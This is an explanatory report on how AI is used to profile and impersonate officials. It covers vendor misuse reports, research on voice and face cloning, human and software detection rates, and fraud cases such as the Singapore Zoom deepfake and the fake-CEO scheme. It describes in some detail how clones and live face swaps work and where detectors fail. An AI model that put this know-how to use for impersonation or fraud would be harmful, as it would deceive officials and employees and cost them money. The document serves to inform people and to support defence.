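OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse of their models and publish reports on the accounts they ban. These reports are good evidence of what users asked for, since the companies can read the requests, but they seldom show what happened next.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the nearest thing to tailored influence on officials. Users probably based in China had ChatGPT draft emails to state-level American officials and policy analysts, offering well-paid consulting work under what OpenAI considered a fake corporate identity. They told the model to cite each recipient's public-sector background as a qualification for the job. In one case they supplied screenshots of a person's LinkedIn page. OpenAI thought the aim might be to recruit the recipients, as foreign intelligence services often do through false consultancies.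 It found no evidence of replies and could not establish that anyone had sent the emails. The profile was a few lines of career history, and the users apparently did not try to predict how the person would respond.

OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes an earlier group of accounts that polished and translated letters to a U.S. senator about a nominee for a government post. The writers did try to influence a particular official's decision, but OpenAI could not confirm that the letters were sent and reported no personal research on the senator.

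Another user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running locally. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. Neither damaging a prime minister's reputation nor pressuring politicians through the volume of complaints requires a model of how they make decisions.

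Most of the profiling in these reports concerns critics and dissidents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who wanted to know who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another who wanted to know who organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. Anthropic found much larger operations in 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a religious affairs intelligence office in China had replaced many teams of analysts and used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, a consultant to the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers from mobile operators' data.

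Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Officials have always been among those targets, and an office that can complete thousands of investigations a month could investigate every member of a foreign parliament within a month. The data would determine whether the results went beyond what members publish on their own websites.

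Espionage can supply better data, because private messages can contain the deliberation that is missing from a minister's public record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacker, apparently working for the Russian state, who used Claude to compile lists of targets from public sources and to organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. The hacker took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in bulk, and the targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. Anthropic's account does not mention any attempt to build behavioral models from the messages, but it shows that a state could obtain the material for much better models than researchers have been able to test.

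AI developers can see only how their own products are used. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform on other companies' models, and Klein said that other users had also moved to open models when Anthropic's restrictions got in their way. An intelligence service with a capable model of a foreign minister would have good reason to run it on its own computers, where no developer would find it.

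### Military and commercial models

There is little public evidence of military systems that imitate a named enemy commander, and secrecy may be part of the reason. Ohlberg says that Chinese military and intelligence units, unlike local governments, typically don't publish detailed records of what they buy. The GoLaxy documents briefly mention information about U.S. Navy warships near Taiwan, but this is about ships, not commanders, and The New York Times noted that it could have come from public data. In the published war games, language models play invented leaders, governments and organizations, so the games don't show that any military has a model of a particular general.

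The commercial evidence is similar. Beijing TRS Information Technology, one of GoLaxy's larger competitors, specializes in predicting election results, among other services, and lists China's Ministry of State Security as a customer. But an election forecast concerns millions of voters, so a firm can make a good one without modeling any individual. A product that does model individuals would be technically easy to build. Helm and Dassori modeled 17 central bankers using short biographies, public statements and an inexpensive AI model. A vendor could already sell similar models of legislators or chief executives. Customers would have trouble judging the product, because a model that repeats the party line will predict most of a legislator's votes correctly.

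### Why the same profile serves different purposes

Most people who study an official have ordinary reasons. A diplomat preparing for a summit wants to know which concessions the other side's leader could defend at home. A trade union can rehearse a negotiation against a simulated Keller, and may find a weakness in its argument even if the simulation behaves like a plausible minister rather than like Keller herself. A lobbyist with time for only ten meetings wants to meet undecided legislators. A journalist who compares Keller's promises with her votes is also building a profile.

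All of them need much the same information as someone who wants to deceive her. Suppose a profile records that Keller distrusts the energy industry, listens to the mayor of the plant's town and dislikes making decisions late in the week. With this profile, a campaign group could ask the mayor for help and request a meeting on a Tuesday, and a fraudster could forge a letter from the mayor. Both would rely on the same accurate details, so deleting the sensitive ones would make the profile useless to the campaign group as well.

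The difference lies partly in how the builder got the information and partly in what the builder does afterwards. Reading Keller's speeches is legitimate, unlike breaking into her messages. She can discount what a lobbyist says if he gives his real name and employer, but not if he claims to work for a fake consultancy. Neither test is clear-cut. GoLaxy mixed public biographies with closed household records, and democracies' intelligence agencies also collect secrets about foreign leaders.

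An AI developer usually sees only the request. OpenAI said the supposed consultancy's drafts sometimes looked like plausible recruitment letters, and that ordinary job offers share some features with approaches by foreign intelligence services. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, whose purpose was clear from the request, but it wrote the personalized consulting offers.

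## How convincing is an AI copy of a known person, and can it be detected?

Imitating an official takes far less information than predicting what the official will do. Whether the imitation convinces people depends on who hears it and how long the impostor has to keep it up.

### Separating a voice from the words

Voice cloning works because software can handle the sound of a voice separately from the words. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an encoder that turns a sample of someone's speech into numbers representing features such as tone, accent and cadence, and a decoder that generates new speech with those features. In text-to-speech, the decoder starts from typed text, while voice conversion, as *When voices can be cloned* defines it, changes the voice in another person's speech but keeps the words.

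Voice-cloning systems learn how voices vary from huge collections of speech, so they need little audio from each new speaker. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that 15 to 20 seconds is enough (Hudson and Natanson, *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*). More audio may give a better clone. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) note that one commercial provider suggests at least 30 minutes, and they collected an hour or more for each newsreader they cloned (*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*). The difference matters for a private citizen but hardly for Keller, who has hours of interviews online.

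A cloned voice can sound like Keller's but have the wrong delivery. Text-to-speech software sets the pace and emphasis, which may not match Keller's. With voice conversion, much of the timing and intonation comes from the impostor, so a poor mimic may sound like Keller talking in somebody else's manner. *When voices can be cloned*, which is about singers, similarly distinguishes a voice's recognizable timbre from the expression of a performance.

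### Live faces and prepared video

A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Someone who prepares a deepfake video in advance can generate it many times, keep the best version and repair its flaws. In live face replacement, software finds the impostor's face in each camera frame and draws the target's face over it, matching the impostor's pose and expression. At 30 frames per second, it has about 33 milliseconds per frame, and the other person on the call sees any mistake before it can be fixed. The impostor's build, hands and way of moving usually stay the same.

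Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to live impersonation. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) used a method that needs only one picture of the target. It took 11 to 12 minutes to process a ten-minute video, slightly too slow for a live call, but a lower resolution would have made it fast enough. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes live face replacement from a single public photograph on a consumer graphics card. The 2025 study also matched impostors to celebrities with similar faces, but some good matches still gave poor results.

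The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Senior Personnel At Telecommunications Company Charged With Multimillion Dollar Fraud* (2026) that three senior managers at Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary diverted more than $20 million through several frauds, one of which involved an AI impersonation of a former employee. The managers allegedly hid the employee's departure in 2020 and collected that person's salary until May 2025. When they recorded the departure, the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, and the managers recruited someone to pose as the employee. The department then asked for a video call, in which the impostor allegedly used an AI program to appear with the employee's face.

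These are accusations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. The prosecutors don't say how the call went or whether anyone was suspicious. The call was also a fairly easy test for a fake, because the interviewers were in another country and the employee had left five years earlier. The interviewers may have had little more than a file photograph to compare with the face on the screen.

### Can people hear or see the difference?

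Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial system and tested the clones on 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be AI-generated. The typical listener accepted a clone as the real speaker 83 percent of the time.

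Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger test of the same kind, with 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 American public figures. Their listeners accepted the clone only 59 percent of the time. This looks like a much weaker result until one sees how the listeners judged genuine recordings:

| What the listener heard | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues | "Same person", Tang and Groh |
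|---|---|---|
| Two genuine recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A genuine recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Genuine recordings of two similar people | 11% | 26% |

The two studies agree much better than their headline figures suggest. On a scale where a similar stranger scores 0 and the real person scores 100, the clones score 81 in Barrington's test and 77 in Tang and Groh's. Tang and Groh took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies from one occasion to the next, so their listeners took nearly a third of the genuine pairs for two different people. Cloning raised that share by only about 10 percentage points. (Barrington's figures are for the median listener, while Tang and Groh's are averages over all answers.)

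In a separate task, other listeners in Barrington's study heard one clip at a time and labeled it real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game to collect 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on 138 speech-generating systems. Players caught 71 percent of the fakes overall but only 61 percent of those from commercial systems, the same as in Barrington's study. The overall detection rate for fakes had barely changed since a similar game in 2021, when players caught 73 percent. But accuracy on genuine speech fell from 73 to 64 percent, so players in the newer game mistook more than a third of real recordings for fakes.

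Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of recorded speech, though some of the drop could also come from differences in the recordings or in who chose to play. If the distrust is real, an official like Keller might call her ministry in an emergency and fail to convince anyone of her identity. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, however, listeners were consistently biased toward calling voice clones human.

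Video gives people more evidence to judge by. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers correctly identified 79 percent of real videos and 72 percent of deepfakes. They were equally confident about both, so they could not use their confidence to tell when a fake had fooled them.

Practice helps a little. Players in Müller and Choong's game improved from 67 percent in their first five rounds to 71 percent after fifteen, but stopped improving at around twenty. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also describes the gains from training as modest. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech without making them better at identifying it. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reports a larger improvement, but it gave viewers feedback and then showed them the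 same videos again, and it acknowledges that they may simply have remembered the answers.

Most of these participants knew they were looking for fakes and had nothing else to do, whereas a finance clerk on the telephone is thinking about the payment. Gohsen and colleagues tested one kind of distraction by giving 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally make them worse at detecting the clones, and watching related news footage while listening made them better. But a simple memory task is much milder than pressure from an apparent superior. As *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out, most listening tests use short clips without context, whereas a fraudulent call comes with a story and a request.

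### Does knowing the speaker help?

Keller's private secretary has heard her voice every day for years, so results from listeners who don't know the speaker's voice might not apply to him. The evidence on whether familiarity helps is mixed. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50 percent for unfamiliar voices and about 80 percent for familiar ones. In the paper's own test, 28 Spanish listeners judged 77 percent of clips correctly when they knew the celebrity's voice and 74 percent when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

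Two other results point in the opposite direction. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime* gives preliminary findings from 120 listeners, who recognized 63 percent of the Donald Trump fakes and about 73 percent of the fakes of Linus Sebastian, who is less famous. With only two speakers, the gap may just mean that the Trump clone was better. One listener decided that a clip was really Trump because the speaker sounded like an "idiot". That listener was judging the content by an opinion of Trump, and a fraudster can write words to fit such an opinion. In a study that Gohsen and colleagues reviewed, participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognized it correctly in only 37 percent of cases.

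In *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the voices of people whom listeners knew personally rather than from television, although with only 17 listeners. Familiarity made no significant difference to how accurately they judged whether two sentences came from the same person. They answered faster for acquaintances and gave lower similarity ratings, which Zhou and colleagues read as a sign of finer discrimination. But the ratings were lower for genuine pairs as well as for clones.

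*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025) found clearer signs that friends hear something strangers miss. The researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. The 47 participants rated clones of themselves and their friends no higher than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, and often lower. Strangers tended to rate the same clones higher than the recordings, perhaps because cloning smooths out accents and mannerisms. Similarly, participants in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) often recognized a familiar person's cloned voice while remarking on how it differed from the original.

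A listener may notice that a cloned voice sounds odd without suspecting fraud. Keller's secretary might blame a cold or a bad line, and he expects to hear her when her number appears on his phone. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes staged scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person heard the other's cloned voice coming from a number they trusted. The calls were highly persuasive. The study gathered people's experiences but did not measure a success rate, and it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

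People may be more likely to mistake a deepfake for a real video when they know the person's face. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed people silent videos while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Viewers accepted 27 percent of the deepfakes as genuine, and 32 percent when the person shown was a familiar public figure. But they identified human look-alikes with 95 percent accuracy. Anyone who knows the real face can see that a look-alike's is slightly different, whereas a deepfake shows the right face with flaws in the image, so recognizing the person doesn't expose it. Neither brain activity nor eye movements differed significantly between real and deepfake videos. Many of the clips came from a collection first released in 2019, and newer fakes may be harder to spot.

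### Copying how someone writes

In a text message, an AI can copy only a person's wording, opinions and knowledge. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on replies on a Chinese microblog, messages on Telegram, and lines spoken by characters in eight novels. Each model received background on the person, including earlier posts or remarks. In one task it had to pick the person's real reply from four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. In another it wrote the reply itself, and GPT-5 judged the result.

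Claude Sonnet 4 was best at picking the real reply, averaging 76 percent: 90 percent on the novels, 84 percent on Telegram and 54 percent on the microblog. The novels score is probably inflated because the books are in the public domain and the model may have read them in training. AI models also wrote the wrong options for the novels, so a model might sometimes have spotted the only line written by a human. The wrong options on the microblog were other users' real replies, so the 54 percent score better indicates how well the model recognized an individual.

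Writing a convincing reply was harder. GPT-5 had the best average score, but the judge preferred its reply to three wrong options only 48.5 percent of the time. Its replies averaged 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the person's real reply. Across all the tasks, models did best at matching people's vocabulary and opinions and worst at matching their tone and recalling details from their past.

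Du and colleagues conclude that the models remain considerably below human performance. In their direct comparison, three annotators and GPT-5 answered the same 50 microblog questions. The annotators' majority vote was right on 33 and GPT-5 was right on 30, but this difference is too small to show that people are better. The annotators were also strangers who had read the same posts as the model, and someone who knew the writer would be a more demanding judge.

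Few of these studies use judges who know the person being imitated. Only software judged Desai and colleagues' imitations of Reddit users and the posts generated to imitate members of Congress. Guo and colleagues asked a volunteer's acquaintances to judge the imitation, but they modeled only that one volunteer.

Ghostwriting makes some imitations of officials easier. A formal letter from Keller needs to match her office's style, and the ministry's website has hundreds of examples. Nobody will be surprised if the letter lacks her personal turns of phrase. A late-night text to her closest adviser, though much shorter, is harder to fake because the adviser knows how she abbreviates, what she jokes about and what they discussed that afternoon.

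### From a voicemail to a conversation

Farid said voicemails work particularly well for an impostor "because it's not interactive". The impostor writes the message, generates it as many times as necessary and sends the best version. The recipient can't ask what Keller meant or why she needs the money today. In a live call, the impostor has to answer such questions immediately, in her voice, without contradicting what the recipient already knows.

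The more answers a fraudster has to give, the more likely the secretary is to detect the impersonation. Suppose the secretary has a 5 percent chance of noticing something wrong in any one answer, independently of the others. The fraudster then has a 95 percent chance of getting through one answer undetected, but only a 36 percent chance of getting through twenty (0.95^20). In real conversations, the chances aren't independent. A secretary who has accepted the voice may explain away later slips, and one who has become suspicious will listen harder.

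Some evidence suggests that people can more easily tell cloned voices from real ones when the speech is longer and less scripted. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57 percent for clips of people reading a text aloud, 77 percent for people speaking freely, and 83 percent for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not fully separate the two effects. In a study by López-Jareño and colleagues, listeners correctly judged 66 percent of interview clips and 55 percent of audiobook clips overall. The gap was wider for clips in Spanish, their own language (75 and 58 percent), than for clips in Japanese (58 and 53 percent). Barrington's team suggests asking a caller open-ended questions.

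This advice may work less well against voice conversion. Both experiments used clones that spoke from transcripts, so the software had to generate natural hesitations and emphasis. In voice conversion, the impostor supplies these by speaking, and the software only has to change the sound. The impostor still has to know what to say. A language model with Keller's public statements could supply her position on reactors, but it could not supply what she told her secretary on Tuesday unless somebody had stolen their messages.

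Such knowledge also has to matter in the conversation. An exit interview follows a predictable list of questions, and someone calling a bank may need only a few personal details. An impostor can keep a call short by claiming to be boarding a plane, and a call that short is hardly more demanding than a voicemail.

### What detection software can do

*Deepfake Media Forensics* describes two kinds of audio detector. Some search the signal for traces left by a generator, which may be inaudible, while others examine more complex aspects of speech. Speaker recognition, by contrast, compares a recording with a known voice to establish who is talking, and a good clone is designed to pass that comparison. Tang and Groh warn that a bank's voice authentication system would probably accept clones of a customer's voice, including some that human listeners would reject.

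Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the human players, and it was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people. But it scored only about 84 percent on two newer families of generators, one of which builds speech piece by piece, as a language model builds text. Detectors learn from examples, and the researchers note that they often do poorly on generators missing from those examples. The laboratory figure therefore probably overstates how well a detector would work against a fraudster with a new system. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* calls reliable detection a largely unresolved problem, because developers keep producing new cloning methods.

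Even a detector that is 94.5 percent accurate would cause trouble on a busy switchboard. Suppose Keller's ministry receives 10,000 calls a month, five of them from voice clones, and the detector correctly classifies 94.5 percent of both real and fake calls. It would probably catch at least four of the five clones, but it would also raise about 550 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct, and staff would soon ignore the alerts. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5.5 percent to about 0.05 percent. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce false alarms but let more clones through.

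The same detector is more useful if it checks only calls that ask for a payment or for confidential information. If 100 of the 10,000 calls do so, and all five clones are among them, the detector produces about five false alarms and five correct ones. A clerk could follow up all ten. But a call that passes the check could still be fake, and Barrington and colleagues warn that an imperfect detector can give people a false sense of security.

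Telephone calls also remove some of the evidence. A traditional telephone line carries frequencies up to about 3,400 hertz, while the clips in Barrington's study could contain frequencies up to about 22,000 hertz. Any trace a generator leaves above 3,400 hertz is lost before the call reaches the detector. Compression by internet calling services discards further detail and can distort genuine speech, which may cause false alarms. High accuracy on clean recordings therefore doesn't show how well a detector would work on a phone call.

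Barrington and colleagues point out that most forensic methods analyze a recording after the call, when the clerk may already have sent the money. Software that checks calls as they happen would have to monitor every call, including genuine ones, which raises privacy concerns. Generators could instead add an inaudible watermark that the receiving phone detects, but fraudsters would then switch to generators that don't add one.

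On a video call, detection software can ask the caller to do something that is difficult for face-swapping software. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* combined ordinary detectors with random instructions to turn the head, change expression or cover part of the face. A live face swap may break down when a hand passes in front of the face, because the software must work out which parts to hide. The paper tested the approach in 108 live sessions in which six people impersonated 24 others. Some gestures gave little or no benefit, so asking for an arbitrary movement is not a reliable check.

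### Detectors for one leader

A detector can also learn how one person moves. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues developed this approach in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019) for a handful of American politicians, including Barack Obama. Their software tracked 20 features of the face and head, such as a raised eyebrow, a parted lip or a tilt of the head. It then calculated how strongly each pair of features rose and fell together over ten seconds of video. Twenty features make 190 pairs, so each clip became a list of 190 numbers. If a politician usually tilts her head when she frowns, the number for that pair will be high.

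The system learned the normal range of these numbers from genuine video of the person and flagged clips that fell outside it. It needed no deepfakes of that person, so it did not depend on having seen a particular generator. When an impostor wears Keller's face, the expressions and head movements are still the impostor's, and their combination doesn't fit her. When someone changes only Keller's mouth in a real video to match new words, the mouth no longer moves with the rest of her face as it usually does. These patterns should also survive video compression better than tiny flaws in the image.

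Agarwal and colleagues recognized, however, that a politician moves differently when reading a speech to the camera than when answering an interviewer. A detector trained on Keller's televised speeches might therefore flag a genuine call from her kitchen as fake. In *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, Boháček and Farid (2022) added hand gestures and features of the voice, and trained their system on several hours of genuine video of Zelenskyy.

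Building a separate detector for every official takes work, and there may not be enough video of a junior minister to train one. In *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues (2023) instead trained one system on genuine videos of many people, so that it learned what tends to distinguish one speaker's face and voice from another's. Without further training, the system can check a new video of Keller by comparing it with a few genuine ones. For live calls, *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* examines where the person on the screen is looking.

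All of these detectors look for behavior that the impostor fails to copy, so they will work less well if generators learn to reproduce a person's movements as well as the face. They are also more useful to a broadcaster than to the finance clerk who answers a call from Keller. A broadcaster that receives a video of a president announcing a surrender has time to compare it with hours of genuine footage, while the clerk has only a voice to judge and needs to know whether it is genuine before she hangs up.

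## What happened in the known impersonation cases?

In most of the known cases, the target had more to go on than a voice or face. The impostors usually sent messages first and gave the target a reason to keep quiet, and they often produced a second person, such as a lawyer, to confirm the story. Most wanted money or access to accounts. Several used AI to imitate a minister or chief executive, but there is little evidence that any of them predicted how a particular target would decide.

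### A false government meeting in Singapore

In 2026 a man in Singapore received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, and showed his photograph. It told the man to attend a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. According to The Star's *Victim loses at least S$4.9mil in scam involving deepfakes*, an email in the Secretary's name also asked the man for urgent funding related to the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf. The email came from an address at Proton, a commercial provider. It included a letter of guarantee with the prime minister's signature, promising that the government would repay the money within 15 business days. The man also signed a non-disclosure agreement.

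The meeting took place on Zoom, and police later obtained the footage. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* describes a briefing about the strait. The supposed participants included Singapore's president, a cabinet minister, Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and the investment firm BlackRock. The impostors introduced the victim as one of the private-sector participants. A deepfake of the prime minister gave the closing remarks and acknowledged the victim's attendance. Someone posing as a lawyer then separately contacted the victim, who transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) to a company's bank account.

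The impostors seem to have prepared nearly all of the meeting in advance. Police concluded that they had laid false audio over recorded video, because the speakers' lips didn't match their words and all the speech came through a single Zoom account. The police describe no exchange between the victim and the faked officials, so the impostors may never have had to answer a question. Only the introduction and closing remarks referred to this victim, so the rest could have been used on anyone.

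Police said the scammers appeared to choose business people who had dealt with government officials before. Such people would be less surprised than others by a message from the Secretary to the Cabinet, and might want to stay on good terms with the government. To find them, the scammers had to know who had dealt with officials, but not how any of them made decisions.

Despite the flaws in the video, the victim paid. He felt only later that something was wrong, and then contacted the real Secretary, who had sent him nothing. His official contacts made him a suitable target, but they may also have made this check easy.

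He was probably not the first person the scammers approached in this way. On May 9, five days before the public warning, police had charged three people with SIM card offenses linked to earlier cases that used the same method. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes how criminals across the region copy the faces and voices of national leaders.

### False chief executives and false lawyers

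In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York described a fraud that also ended with a fake lawyer. Their announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. No court has convicted any of the three accused on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the allegations, according to Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*.

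The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, and often chose people in their accounting departments. According to the Associated Press story *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (ABC News, 2026), an employee received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, the impostors used AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes face, and told the employee to contact lawyers at a large law firm. The group impersonated the lawyers too, and one of the fake lawyers told the employee where to send the money. *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (ABC News, 2026) dates the scheme from July 2024 to February 2026 and puts the companies' losses at more than $129 million.

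One of the accused played most of the British lawyers, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the script as designed to stop victims from discussing the matter with colleagues. The calls were therefore live but partly scripted. The group also allegedly used AI to look and sound like the lawyers, according to *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026). The imitations hardly needed to be accurate, because an employee in accounts had probably never heard the lawyer speak. The law firm's real name, which the employee could look up, was more useful.

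Heaton, a technology consultant, argues that the fake lawyer mattered more than the deepfake. The lawyer made it seem that professionals had already examined the request, and the need for confidentiality gave the employee a reason to avoid the colleague who normally approves payments. The script supports the point about confidentiality. News reports of the indictment don't explain how the companies discovered that the executives and lawyers were impostors.

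The indictment lists six losses, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds them up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total and an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid, which would be roughly 1 percent of the companies approached if the group approached 2,000. The other losses may have been smaller. If they averaged $500,000, about 200 companies paid, or 10 percent of the same 2,000.

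Either way, most of the targets didn't pay. A group that can try thousands of companies doesn't need to predict which employee will comply, because it can send the requests and see who does. A lobbyist who needs the vote of one minister, Anna Keller, on Friday can't move on to someone else if she refuses.

The best-known earlier case used a similar two-stage method. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email in the chief financial officer's name about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a fraud, but then joined a video conference in which the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present. All of them were fakes, and Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had made them from videos downloaded in advance. The fakes gave orders and hardly conversed. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, or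 about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud after checking with head office. The call overcame the suspicion that the email had raised, which is good evidence that familiar faces can make a fraud more convincing.

### Impostors who approach officials

In these frauds, the impostors posed as an official or executive and used that person's authority to deceive someone else. Other impostors have approached officials directly, usually posing as another official.

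In 2025 someone posing as the U.S. secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used texts, voicemails and the messaging service Signal, according to *AI tech used to impersonate Rubio in messages* (Lee, 2025). The State Department warned its embassies in a cable. Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams* quotes the department's assessment that the aim was to gain "access to information or accounts". American authorities didn't know who was responsible.

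A State Department official told Lee that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated". The reports don't explain how the department learned of the attempts. The impostor had to imitate Rubio's voice in the voicemails but didn't have to respond to anyone live, and apparently knew little about the recipients beyond their positions and how to reach them. Foreign ministers are also hard to deceive for long this way, because their staff can ask the State Department whether Rubio called.

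A few weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported a similar campaign in the name of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Elected officials and business executives received texts and calls from someone who seemed to have the contact list from her personal phone. Some heard a voice like hers, possibly AI-generated, but the calls didn't come from her number. The impostor could have used the list to see who might expect to hear from Wiles, but not to learn what she and her contacts knew about each other. According to the newspaper, some recipients became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about President Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer, or wrote more formally than she usually did.

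Officials' habits could make impersonation easier. Axios noted that members of the administration relied heavily on Signal for confidential conversations, and that Trump reportedly answered his personal phone no matter who called. A minister whose colleagues often write from private accounts has less reason to question a message from an unfamiliar account.

In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials since April, and that many of the recipients were current or former officials. Canadian agencies published a similar warning in June, according to Axios. By December, the FBI had traced such activity back to at least 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) lists cabinet members, White House staff, state officials and members of Congress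 among the people impersonated. The targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances.

According to the December warning, the impostors began with a subject that the target knew well, and almost immediately asked to continue on an encrypted messaging service. There they might ask about trade and security negotiations, offer a meeting with the president, or mention that the target was being considered for a company's board. They asked for money, copies of passports, or an introduction to somebody else. Some asked for a code that would give them access to the target's contact list, and so to more people who would trust a message from the target. The FBI didn't publish how many people the impostors contacted or how many complied.

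All of this required some knowledge of the target, but mostly the kind found in an official biography. Someone posing as an official can ask Keller about energy just by knowing that she is energy minister. An offer of a meeting with the president would appeal to many people, so making one requires no profile of the target.

### The call to Senator Cardin

The clearest known case of a live deepfake conversation with a senior official is a September 2024 Zoom call with Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, emailed Cardin to arrange the call and probably used a deepfake on it. Senate security staff later described the call in a notice to other offices, and NBC News obtained the notice (*Sen. Ben Cardin says he was targeted by apparent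 deepfake call*, 2024).

The caller looked and sounded as Kuleba had in earlier meetings. But he asked politically charged questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Punchbowl News, which broke the story, reported that the questions troubled the participants. Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. The FBI began an investigation.

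The impostor had therefore solved the problem most deepfake research addresses, but failed because of what he said. He knew that Cardin dealt with Ukraine and would take a call from Kuleba, and he could reply in real time, but he either didn't know how Kuleba would talk to an American senator or chose to ignore it.

With a better behavioral model of Kuleba, the impostor could have recognized that the questions were out of character. But perhaps the impostor wanted an embarrassing statement about the election, which an experienced diplomat would be unlikely to request. An impostor who wants something the real person would never ask for has to act out of character at some point, however good the model is. A patient impostor might have approached the subject gradually or settled for a less valuable answer.

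The fake prime minister's officials also acted out of character when they asked for money, because Singapore's government never asks citizens to transfer it. The scammers explained the request with an emergency, a letter of guarantee and a group of distinguished participants. This changed what the victim believed about the circumstances, and it required no detailed knowledge of how Lawrence Wong makes decisions.

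### Stolen accounts and genuine footage

In November 2026 the FBI described a fraud it calls FaceStealer, in which the impostors knew far more about their targets' relationships. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) reports that hackers working for North Korea stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months and tried to compromise open-source software, which many other programs depend on. The hackers mostly impersonated people who were not officials, and deceived those people's friends and colleagues in the technology industry.

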